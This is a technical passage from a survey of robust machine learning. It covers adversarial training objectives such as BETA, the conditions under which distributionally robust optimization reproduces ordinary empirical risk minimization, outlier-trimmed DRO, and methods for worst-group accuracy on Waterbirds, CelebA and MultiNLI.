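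Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker a different objective, the *margin* by which the score of a wrong class exceeds that of the correct one. Their attack, BETA, maximizes this margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the largest result. If the largest possible margin is positive, the attack has found an error; otherwise, no permitted change can cause one. This guarantee assumes that the attack finds the true maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network may not do. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy on the attacked images, so the players have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

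The objection to the attacker's loss applies only with three or more classes. With two classes, the cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{\text{margin}})$, which rises with the margin, so both attackers choose the same perturbation. Yet minimizing cross-entropy can fail even then, because of the learner's loss. In the three-point game, give the classifier the score

$$f(x) = \frac{x - 1/2}{100},$$

and let it predict +1 when the score is positive. This is the earlier threshold at 1/2, which is always wrong under attack. But its scores are so close to zero that its adversarial cross-entropy is only 0.698. The lowest possible value is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, because the adversary can make the two classes identical. Dividing by a larger number brings the cross-entropy as close to the minimum as we like, while the error under attack stays at 100% instead of the attainable 50%. BETA does not fix this, since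 its attack is the same here.

A surrogate is *adversarially consistent* if driving the adversarial surrogate risk toward its minimum also drives the adversarial error toward its minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed cite a 2022 result by Meunier and others that a family of commonly used surrogates lacks this property. As Robey and colleagues recount, two groups claimed that no convex surrogate has a related property, calibration, for linear models, but Awasthi and others challenged that claim in 2021 and extended the analysis to other models.

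A loss avoids the failure in the three-point game if it is 1 for every wrong label and falls linearly to 0 as the size of a correct score rises from 0 to some $\rho > 0$. The tiny scores now have an adversarial risk close to 1, while a constant score of $-\rho$ has a risk of 1/2. In *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), Frank and Niles-Weed use such a loss to transfer their minimax theorem back to the 0-1 loss. On any fixed distribution, the lowest risk under this loss equals the lowest error rate. The adversary can therefore force the same value in both games, and the optimal predictor for the new loss also minimizes the adversarial error. However, the loss is not convex, and it is flat for wrong predictions, so its gradient gives the learner no direction for correcting them.

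The experiments by Robey and colleagues support a narrower conclusion than their theory does. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with five attacks. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any single attack, for both the checkpoint that did best on validation data and the last checkpoint.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy (best checkpoint) | Under attack (best checkpoint) | Under attack (last checkpoint) |
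|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| MART, a modified version | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 attack steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 attack steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA nearly eliminated robust overfitting, but its advantage was small when all methods could stop at their best checkpoint. It also runs nine attacks per image instead of one, because it attacks toward each wrong class in CIFAR-10. BETA changes the attack's strength as well as its objective, so the experiment does not show that the surrogate loss causes robust overfitting. Meunier and colleagues also saw less overfitting as they added networks to their mixtures, while keeping the surrogate loss for both players.

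When used to test trained networks, BETA was almost as strong as AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models from 2021 to 2023, the two accuracy estimates differed by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the best model was 70.69% accurate under AutoAttack. An earlier attack that also targets wrong classes one at a time was at least as strong as BETA on every model. Researchers had therefore already corrected most of the attacker's problem in testing. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues again for separate objectives, and still leaves open whether BETA converges and how many examples the training method needs.

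### Regret under perturbations

Papers on this game often study a predictor's excess adversarial risk, which is how far its adversarial risk is above the minimum. This differs from worst-case regret, which compares the predictor with a specialist that knows which attack the adversary has chosen, rather than with the most robust predictor. In the three-point game, the constant classifier has no excess adversarial risk, but its worst-case regret is 1/2. If the adversary does not change the data, the constant classifier is wrong half the time, while the classifier that predicts +1 on both outer points makes no errors.

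No classifier has a worst-case regret below 1/2 in this game. The adversary can swap the classes by moving the +1 points to 0 and half of the −1 points to each side. This leaves the input distribution unchanged but reverses every label, so any classifier's error rates on the original and swapped data add up to 1. Each dataset has a specialist that makes no errors on it, so a classifier's regret on each dataset equals its error rate, and at least one of the two regrets is 1/2 or more.

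The swap also shows why subtracting a benchmark may change little when the adversary moves inputs. A fixed attack can reveal the label to a classifier trained against it. In the linear game of Balcan and colleagues, the strongest attack reverses the non-robust features, but a classifier trained on the reversed features still predicts the label very well. The benchmark is then close to zero, so regret is almost the same as risk. Regret and risk differ more when the attack makes the classes overlap, because even a classifier trained against that attack then makes errors.

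Worst-case regret has been more useful in regression, as in the analysis by Nietert and Kuhn. For images, Słowik and Bottou see a more basic difficulty in choosing which changes to permit. A small radius leaves out many changes that people cannot see, so the trained network may still be easy to fool. A large radius may include changes that would confuse people too, and these can dominate the worst case, as the bad cameras did. The learner then needs calibration constants to account for the extra difficulty, but estimating them for so many possible changes is impractical.

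## When minimizing worst-case loss does not change the classifier

Robust training can produce the same classifier as ordinary training. This can happen when the goal is a low error rate and the adversary can reweight the examples freely but cannot alter them. Hu and colleagues proved three theorems showing this for divergence balls. They called the results surprising because the ball is meant to prepare the classifier for a test distribution that differs from the training distribution.

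### Two classifiers and two adversaries

Suppose a majority group makes up 90% of the data and a minority group the other 10%. Classifier F is wrong on 10% of the examples in each group. Classifier G makes no errors on the majority but is wrong on 80% of the minority, so its overall error rate is 8%.

An adversary who may give any example a weight of up to 4 puts that weight on the misclassified examples, which multiplies both error rates by 4. An adversary who may only change the group proportions draws the whole test set from the group with the higher error rate.

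| Adversary | Error of F | Error of G | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% | G |
| Free weights up to 4 | 40% | 32% | G |
| Free weights up to 10 | 100% | 80% | G |
| Group proportions | 10% | 80% | F |

With a cap of 4, the adversary cannot put all the weight on the minority, which requires a cap of at least 10. But raising the cap to 10 does not help F, because the adversary can then put all the weight on F's errors, which are spread evenly over both groups and may have nothing in common except that F makes them. At caps of 12.5 or higher, both classifiers have a worst-case error of 100%, so the criterion ranks them equally.

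*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in general, a classifier with an ordinary error of $p$ has a worst-case error of $\min(1, Bp)$ under a cap of $B$. This never falls as $p$ rises, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error.

### Why free weights preserve the ranking

The first theorem of Hu and colleagues extends this to any f-divergence ball with a positive radius $\delta$. As long as a classifier's worst-case error is below 1, it is lower than another classifier's exactly when its ordinary error is lower. The proof has three steps:

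1. The 0-1 loss has only two values, so the adversary's gain depends only on the total weight of the errors. Replacing the weights on the errors by their average, and doing the same for the correct examples, leaves the gain unchanged. It cannot increase the divergence, because $\phi$ is convex. The adversary therefore needs only two different weights.

2. To raise the error from $p$ to $q$, these weights have to be $q/p$ on the errors and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ on the rest. The divergence is then
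$$D(q,p) = p\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) + (1-p)\,\phi\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right),$$
and the worst-case error is the largest $q$ for which this is at most $\delta$. It depends on how many examples the classifier gets wrong, but not on which ones.

3. Let the first classifier have a worst-case error $q$ below 1, and let a second have a higher ordinary error $p'$. If $p'$ is at least $q$, the second classifier reaches $q$ without any reweighting, and the adversary can raise its error further unless it is already 1. If $p'$ lies between $p$ and $q$, we use the fact that $D(q,\cdot)$ is convex. It is at most $\delta$ at $p$ and zero at $q$, so it is strictly below $\delta$ at $p'$. The adversary can therefore reach $q$ with part of the radius left over, and go beyond it.

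For a Pearson ball that is not too large, the worst-case risk is the mean loss plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the losses. A 0-1 loss with error rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so at a given radius $\delta$ the worst-case risk depends only on $p$. At $\delta = 0.5$, the worst-case error is 31% for F and 27% for G. If the adversary can only reweight groups, the variance of the group error rates replaces $p(1-p)$. This variance is zero for F and 0.0576 for G, so the worst-case errors become 10% and 25%.

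The proof needs both a loss with two values and an adversary who may weight each example separately. In the earlier four-point example, where losses ranged from 0 to 5, a cap of 2 reversed the ranking of two predictors. The theorem implies that a developer who chooses regularization strength by worst-case error over a divergence ball will choose the same setting as one who uses only ordinary error, unless the worst-case errors have reached 1.

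### What changes with a surrogate loss

Classifiers are trained to minimize a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which takes many values, so the first theorem does not apply to the training objective. The second theorem covers an idealized version of this case, where the learner knows the full training distribution and may use any measurable function. The *Bayes classifier* predicts the most probable label at every input and has the lowest attainable error. A surrogate is *classification-calibrated* if minimizing its ordinary risk over all functions yields the Bayes classifier, as it does for cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the exponential loss.

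Hu and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of calibrated losses and a differentiable $\phi$, minimizing the worst-case surrogate risk also leads to the Bayes classifier of the training distribution. More precisely, every robust solution agrees with that classifier on inputs that have positive probability under the worst-case weights, and at least one solution agrees with it everywhere. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, every example gets a positive weight, so all solutions agree with it everywhere.

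To see why, suppose that 70% of the labels at some input are positive but the robust classifier predicts negative there. This could be a best response only if the worst-case weights made negative labels the majority. But a classifier that predicts negative has a higher loss on the positive examples, so the adversary would gain by moving weight back to them, which means the weights were not the worst case. The adversary can still lower the share of positives from 70% to, say, 60%. The learner would then predict a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7, but the predicted label would still be positive.

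With a finite dataset and a limited predictor class, the decision boundary can move. The third theorem covers this case for models with a single numerical output, including two-class neural networks. The adversary can always choose worst weights that do not decrease as the loss increases. Let $h(\ell)$ be the weight of an example with loss $\ell$. By Danskin's theorem, a stationary point of the robust objective satisfies

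$$\sum_i h(\ell_i)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_i = 0.$$

The same equation describes a stationary point of ERM with a loss whose slope is $h(\ell)$ times the original. Hu and colleagues call such a loss *steeper*. For a Kullback–Leibler ball, the weights and the steeper loss are both proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. For the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the score times the label, setting $\lambda = 1$ gives $1 + e^{-m}$, which is the exponential loss plus a constant.

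If the original loss is convex and calibrated and depends only on $m$, the steeper loss is also convex and calibrated, as long as the adversary gives some weight to examples with a score of zero. Robust training then has the same target as ERM, the most probable labels under the training distribution. The Kullback–Leibler ball always meets this condition on the weights, but a large Pearson ball may not.

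This theorem is weaker than the other two because the steeper loss depends on the solution, and two calibrated losses can produce different linear classifiers from the same data. Robust training could therefore still change some labels, but the theorem gives no reason to expect those changes to help on a shifted distribution.

### The experiments

Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers with cross-entropy using ERM, DRO with a separate weight for each example, and DRO with one weight per group. Both DRO methods used a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5. On eight datasets the groups were the classes. On the other four they were sub-categories of the classes, such as the ten digits when the task was to tell odd from even. The table gives four of the twelve comparisons, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The "group-shift error" is the worst-case error when the adversary may only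 reweight groups within the ball.

| Dataset (groups) | Ordinary error: ERM | Free weights | Group weights | Group-shift error: ERM | Free weights | Group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (classes) | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| blood (classes) | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| satimage (classes) | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
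| letter (sub-categories) | 17.5% | 28.0% | 34.2% | 52.1% | 60.1% | 43.0% |

On *adult*, a set of census records, free weights changed almost nothing, while group weights cut the group-shift error by more than a third. Free weights gave a higher average ordinary error than ERM in all twelve comparisons. By the first theorem, a higher ordinary error implies a worst-case error over free weights that is at least as high. Training with free weights therefore did not improve on ERM even in the worst case it was designed for, when measured by classification error instead of surrogate loss.

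Group weights had the lowest group-shift error in eleven comparisons and essentially tied with ERM on *satimage*. Ordinary error sometimes rose sharply, as on *letter*, where it nearly doubled. The test used the same groups and radius as the training, so it confirms that the method achieves its objective but not that a developer would know the right groups in advance.

We can also use the first theorem to calculate the worst-case error over free weights on *adult*, which is about 59% for ERM and 64% for the group-weighted classifier. An evaluator who used this measure would reject the group-weighted classifier, even though it performs far better when the class proportions change.

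On *adult*, the free weights lowered the worst-case surrogate loss from 1.28 to 0.69 by making the model's probabilities almost uninformative. A model that gives everybody a probability of one half has the same loss, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The average loss on unshifted data rose from 0.33 to 0.65, while the error rate hardly changed.

Six of the seven two-class comparisons have the same worst-case value of 0.69, probably because of the size of the ball. At a radius of 0.5, any classifier with an ordinary error above about 10% has a worst-case error above 50%, so hedging is the safest choice. The exception is the *phishing* dataset, where ERM had an error of only 6.1%.

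### Where the theorems do not apply

In regression, the training loss is usually also the loss that matters at test time. A steeper loss can then produce a more robust predictor, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The two-group example is one such case.

The first theorem also does not apply to randomized classifiers, because their expected loss on an example can be between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues describe five classifiers, each 90% accurate, with at least four of them right on every example. With a cap of 10, each classifier on its own has a worst-case error of 100%. If the learner draws one of the five at random, no example has an error probability above 20%, so the worst-case error is 20% and the average accuracy is still 90%.

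Zhai and colleagues trained such mixtures with a form of boosting, which is the repeated game from the earlier section with individual examples in place of groups. On four datasets, the mixtures had a much lower error than ERM on the worst small fraction of the test data, but they achieved this by giving up accuracy on majority examples. Training 30 models took only three to six times as long as training one because each started from a partly trained network. Zhai and colleagues also warn that somebody could resubmit a credit card application until a randomized classifier approves it.

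The most common remedy is to restrict the weights. When the groups are classes, the adversary must reweight all positive examples by the same factor, and this can change even the Bayes classifier. Suppose 25% of all examples are positive, and 30% are positive at some input. If positives become half of the data, the odds at that input triple from 3:7 to 9:7, and the best prediction switches to positive. *Class-Weighted Classification* (2020) minimizes the worst-case risk over a set of class weightings and reports a lower risk on the worst class with a reasonable loss of accuracy.

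Restricting the weights to depend only on the inputs is less reliable. If each input has only one possible label, an adversary who can weight inputs freely can also weight examples freely, so the first theorem still applies.

### When one predictor is best for every group

The weights also make no difference when a single predictor has the lowest risk on every group. That predictor minimizes every term in a weighted sum of group risks, so any positive weights lead to it if the learner knows the true risks. This happens, for example, in a *well-specified* problem, where inputs and labels are related in the same way in every group and the predictor class contains the best rule. Agarwal and Zhang's alignment condition covers all well-specified problems.

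DRO can be a worse choice than ERM here. If the prediction can depend on the group in the two-group example, the best predictor gives 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. Group B's risk is then 0.08, and no predictor can have a lower worst-case risk. But the prediction for A can be anything between −0.18 and 0.38 without raising A's risk above 0.08, so all of these values are optimal under DRO, while only 0.1 is optimal under ERM or minimax regret.

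With limited data, unnecessary weights also make estimates less precise. Suppose both groups have the same mean and noise, and B makes up 10% of the sample. Giving B half the total weight makes 1,000 examples only as informative as 360 unweighted ones.

The bird photographs belong to this case in principle. The bird determines the label on any background, so a perfect classifier would be best for all four groups, whatever their proportions. The ERM networks' poor results on waterbirds over land are consistent with this, because the theory assumes that the true risks are known.

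### Outliers

A steeper loss gives more influence to the examples that a model fits worst. Under the logistic loss, an example with $m = -5$ has about twice as much influence on the classifier as one on the decision boundary. Under the exponential loss, it has 148 times as much. If the example has a wrong label, most of this influence is harmful.

*DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years. DRO with free weights was less accurate than ERM, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, dropping the 200 with the highest loss under ERM in each of five rounds. DRO became accurate and stable on the remaining data. When they reversed 20% of the remaining labels, ERM was only slightly affected, but DRO became unstable again and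 much less accurate.

Their fix discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses in each training batch and applies DRO to the rest. A discarded example can be used again if the model later fits it better. In the table, free weights are capped, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over groups that the training algorithm was not given.

| Dataset | ERM | Free weights | Free weights after discarding |
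|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Celebrity photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The result on celebrity photographs does not contradict the first theorem, even though free weights helped the worst group without discarding. Average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%, so with a cap of 10, the worst-case error rose from about 50% to 100%. The benefit to the group was a side effect of training on a surrogate, and a developer who measured only worst-case error over free weights would have missed that benefit. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the best model. None of the selection methods they tried without such labels was satisfactory.

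They also prove a guarantee for data in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ comes from an arbitrary source. If the squared loss has a bounded mean on the clean data, the capped worst-case risk on those data is within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the minimum, and no method can improve on that rate in general. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) objects that robust statistics usually places such conditions on the data rather than on the losses. The difference matters in regression because the squared error grows without limit as a prediction moves away from the data, so no bound can hold for all predictions.

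*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a filter of this kind to a smoother form of DRO, which still overemphasizes outliers even though it does not optimize for the worst case directly. The resulting method is consistent whenever ERM with the same kind of filter is consistent.

A filter based only on losses cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare but correct example. The smallest group in the celebrity photographs makes up about 0.8% of the data, so discarding the 1% of examples with the highest loss could in principle remove the whole group. Zhai and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as they discarded more examples, peaking at 0.5%.

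When the learner discards a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, the worst-case error of any classifier whose error $p$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ still depends only on $p$, not on which groups the errors fall in. With a cap of $B$, it is $B(p-\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, up to a maximum of 1. If the learner discards 2% of the data and the cap is 4, F has a worst-case error of 33% and G of 24%, so minimizing worst-case error still selects G, which is wrong on 80% of the minority.

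## Worst-group accuracy of large neural networks

An adversary who can only reweight known groups can change which classifier is best, but a network large enough to fit every training example can make even these weights irrelevant. Cross-entropy and squared error are never negative, so a network with zero training loss on every group minimizes both

$$\sum_g q_g \hat R_g(f) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_g \hat R_g(f),$$

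where $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ can take any values. The value of the game on the training data is then zero, and every weighting is least favourable. The adversary's usual update also stops changing the weights, because it multiplies each one by $e^{\eta \hat R_g}$, which is 1 when the loss is zero.

Group DRO then ranks all such networks equally, as ERM does. The starting point and the training algorithm determine which network the learner gets and how well that network does on new examples from a small group.

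### Training with and without regularization

Sagawa and colleagues studied this problem with pretrained networks on the bird, celebrity and sentence datasets described earlier, which have since become standard tests.

| Dataset | Label | Misleading clue | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
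| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | words such as "never" in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs where the second sentence follows and contains such a word |

They first trained networks to convergence with default settings, then tried two kinds of regularization, which here means keeping a network from fitting the training data perfectly. One was a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as the default. The other was early stopping, after a single pass through the data for the image networks. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new examples.

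| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

All the networks trained to convergence had a worst-group training accuracy of at least 99%. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on new examples in this setting. This is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but not of Waterbirds, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 16.9 percentage points.

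Regularization made ERM less accurate on the smallest groups of bird and face images, and made group DRO much more accurate. With a strong penalty, the ERM network correctly labelled only 35.7% of its worst Waterbirds training group, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The ERM network could no longer fit every training example, and it made its errors where they added least to the average loss. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties did not help, but early stopping did.

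Group DRO also helped when the groups were only approximately correct. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

### Adjusting for group size

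Even with the strong penalty, small groups generalized worse. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of group DRO fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of this gap to each group's training loss:

$$\min_f \max_g \Big[\hat R_g(f) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big].$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant that the learner tunes. The square root comes from standard generalization bounds, in which the generalization gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. In Słowik and Bottou's terms, the calibration constant is $-C/\sqrt{n_g}$.

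The best value on Waterbirds was $C = 2$, which adds 0.267 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.034 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. If the two adjusted losses are equal, the smaller group's training loss is 0.233 lower. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting $C = 4$ on Waterbirds overcompensated and reduced accuracy on the larger groups.

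The adjusted objective still needs regularization. Every network with zero training loss attains its lowest possible value, $C/\sqrt{56}$, whatever the network's accuracy on new images.

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with upweighting, which samples each group equally often. They tuned the penalty and the stopping time for every method, and they also tuned the size adjustment for group DRO.

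| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, upweighting achieved most of group DRO's improvement over ERM. The difference between upweighting and group DRO there is at most about twice its standard error. That standard error accounts for the limited number of test examples but not for variation between training runs. Group DRO's advantage over upweighting is much clearer on MultiNLI.

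### Why reweighting can end at the ERM solution

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that the weights on the training losses can lose all influence on the fitted model. Their theorems cover upweighting, group DRO and any other method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of these losses, even if the weights change at every step.

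The argument is simplest for a linear model with parameters $\theta$ and squared error. With weights $q_i$ and learning rate $\eta$, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\sum_i q_i\,(\theta_t^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs $x_i$, and the weights affect only the coefficients. The total movement $\theta_t - \theta_0$ is therefore also a linear combination of the inputs. Suppose two parameter vectors of this form both fit every example. Their difference $v$ is also a linear combination of the inputs and satisfies $v^\top x_i = 0$ for every $i$. It is therefore orthogonal to itself, which is possible only if $v = 0$. Gradient descent can thus reach only one model that fits the data, so it converges to the same model under every weighting that drives the training loss to zero.

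The theorem assumes that the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples, and that the training loss approaches zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that the loss approaches zero if every weight converges to a positive limit and the learning rate is small enough.

A small example shows how such a model can fail on a minority. A linear model sees 20 images: nine waterbirds on water, nine landbirds on land, one waterbird on land and one landbird on water. The bird feature is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the background feature is 2 for water and −2 for land. Each image also has a quirk of its own, such as an oddly shaped branch, which is a feature with the value 4 in that image and 0 in all others. The labels are 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Starting from zero, training ends with

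$$\text{score} = \tfrac{7}{19}\,\text{bird} + \tfrac{4}{19}\,\text{background} + \text{quirks}.$$

For the waterbird on land, the bird and the background contribute $7/19 - 8/19 = -1/19$. The image's quirk contributes $20/19$, which brings the score to 1. A new waterbird on land does not have that quirk, so its score is $-1/19$ and the model classifies it as a landbird. Giving the two rare images a hundred times as much weight would lead to the same model.

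The result extends to sufficiently wide fully connected networks trained with squared error. Throughout training, such a network behaves almost like a linear model whose features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, taken at initialization. If these gradients are linearly independent across the training examples, the outputs of the reweighted network and the ERM network differ by at most order $d^{-1/4}$ on any test input of bounded size. Here $d$ is the width of the layers, so halving the bound requires layers 16 times as wide.

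Cross-entropy needs a different argument because no finite parameters bring it to zero. For linear classifiers, Zhai and colleagues prove that the direction of the parameters converges to the *maximum-margin classifier*, which leaves the greatest distance between its boundary and the nearest training example. The weights do not affect this limit either. Late in training, an example with margin $m$ has a loss of about $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ turns this into

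$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\log w)}.$$

Weighting an example by $w$ has the same effect as reducing its margin by $\log w$. A weight of 86 reduces the margin by only 4.5, which becomes negligible as margins grow without limit. There is no matching theorem for unregularized networks with cross-entropy, because their parameters also grow without limit and the linear approximation breaks down.

Weak regularization does not restore the effect of the weights. Zhai and colleagues penalize the distance from the starting point and show that, for squared error, a wide network with training loss below $\varepsilon$ has outputs within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of those from unregularized ERM. For cross-entropy, they show that a regularized network with a low enough loss gives the same labels as a maximum-margin model wherever that model is sufficiently confident.

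These theorems are consistent with the tie on CelebA but do not explain the 16.9-point difference on Waterbirds. They describe the limit of very long training, and training in practice may stop well before that limit. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained only the last layer of several networks, a linear problem to which the maximum-margin result applies. The classifiers had not converged to the maximum-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps.

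Zhai and colleagues conclude that regularization must significantly lower training performance before reweighting the training examples can help. Their theorems measure performance by the loss, which may rise while accuracy hardly changes. On Waterbirds, group DRO with the strong penalty still labelled 99.1% of the training images correctly.

### Keeping the weights effective

Early stopping works in the 20-image example because the group weights have their full effect at the start of training. Starting from zero, the first ERM step makes the background coefficient 1.6 times as large as the bird coefficient. If all four groups have equal weight, the background's contributions cancel and its coefficient is exactly zero after that step. The reweighted model then classifies new birds correctly on either background, and it fails only after further training. A very strong penalty has a similar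 effect because it keeps the parameters close to their starting point, so the solution points in nearly the same direction as the first step.

The example also suggests why early stopping made ERM worse on Waterbirds. After one step, ERM relies mostly on the background and gives a new waterbird on land a clearly negative score. Longer training reduces this reliance, but not by enough in the example.

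Another remedy changes the loss so that the weights still matter in the limit. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) replaces the exponential tail of cross-entropy with a polynomial one. For large margins, the loss is roughly $m^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha > 0$, and a weight $w$ turns it into

$$w\,m^{-\alpha} = \left(\frac{m}{w^{1/\alpha}}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

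A weight of $w$ now has the same effect as dividing the margin by $w^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, a weight of 86 divides the margin by about 9, however large the margin is. Zhai and colleagues note that, for linear classifiers, this makes the limit depend on the weights, and that their theorem extends the result to weights that change during training.

A learner can also directly require a larger margin on small groups. In the 20-image example, if training must give the two rare images scores of size 2 instead of 1, a new waterbird on land scores 0.25 and one on water scores 0.75, so the model classifies both correctly. With cross-entropy, multiplying a score by a constant changes the final classifier, while adding a constant affects only the path of training.

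### Balancing the data

Discarding data can change the fitted model even without regularization, because it changes which inputs the model has to fit. If the learner keeps only one image from each of the four groups in the example, the trained model has a coefficient of zero for the background and 0.2 for the bird. It classifies new birds correctly on either background.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with group DRO on the three earlier datasets and on CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic online comments. *Subsampling* reduces every group to the size of the smallest one. *Reweighting* keeps all the data but samples each group, or each class, equally often. They tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method and ran each combination five times. All the methods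 in the table used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and stopping time.

| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
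| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

The ERM results are far better than the 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Group DRO's advantage over ERM shrinks from 27.7 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41.1 points to 7.2 on CelebA. Both studies chose models by worst-group validation accuracy, but Sagawa and colleagues tried only three penalty strengths per dataset, with a fixed learning rate for each. Much of group DRO's advantage in their image experiments may therefore have come from unsuitable settings for ERM.

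Group subsampling did best on Waterbirds even though it used only 224 of the 4,795 training images. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that such results could mean either that the tasks are too easy or that reweighting makes poor use of the images that subsampling discards.

MultiNLI is the exception, with group DRO 8.4 points ahead of the next best method. Negation words occur in only about 7% of the training pairs, so a model must use other features to do well on the rest. Subsampling to balance the groups removes this fairly mild correlation but leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better because it can adjust the group weights in response to the losses.

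They then repeated the model selection under two restrictions. In one, they chose models by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels. In the other, they kept the group labels but considered only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets.

| Method | Full selection | No group labels in validation | Weak regularization |
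|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 64.1% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 66.4% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 70.2% |

Using group labels only to select the model raised ERM by 15.6 points. Switching from ERM to group DRO, which also uses the labels in training, added another 7.0. A method described as working without group labels may therefore still depend on them if its developers used them to choose the stopping time. Just Train Twice, for example, needs no group labels in training, because it trains a first model briefly and then gives more weight to that model's errors. When model selection also used no group labels, its average fell from 74.1% to 54.4%, below ERM.

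Weak regularization hurt reweighting and group DRO much more than subsampling, as the theory for linear models predicts. Subsampling was also the fastest method, at 5 minutes per pass through the data compared with 39 for group DRO.

### Retraining only the last layer

The errors of an ERM network may come mostly from how its last layer combines features. If the earlier layers have learned to recognize both the bird and the background, a new last layer could rely on the bird alone. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses this idea in a method called deep feature reweighting (DFR):

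1. Train the whole network with ERM.
2. Keep all the layers except the last one fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer on held-out data in which every group is equally common.

DFR needs group labels only for the held-out data, and the last step is ordinary logistic regression, so it requires little computation.

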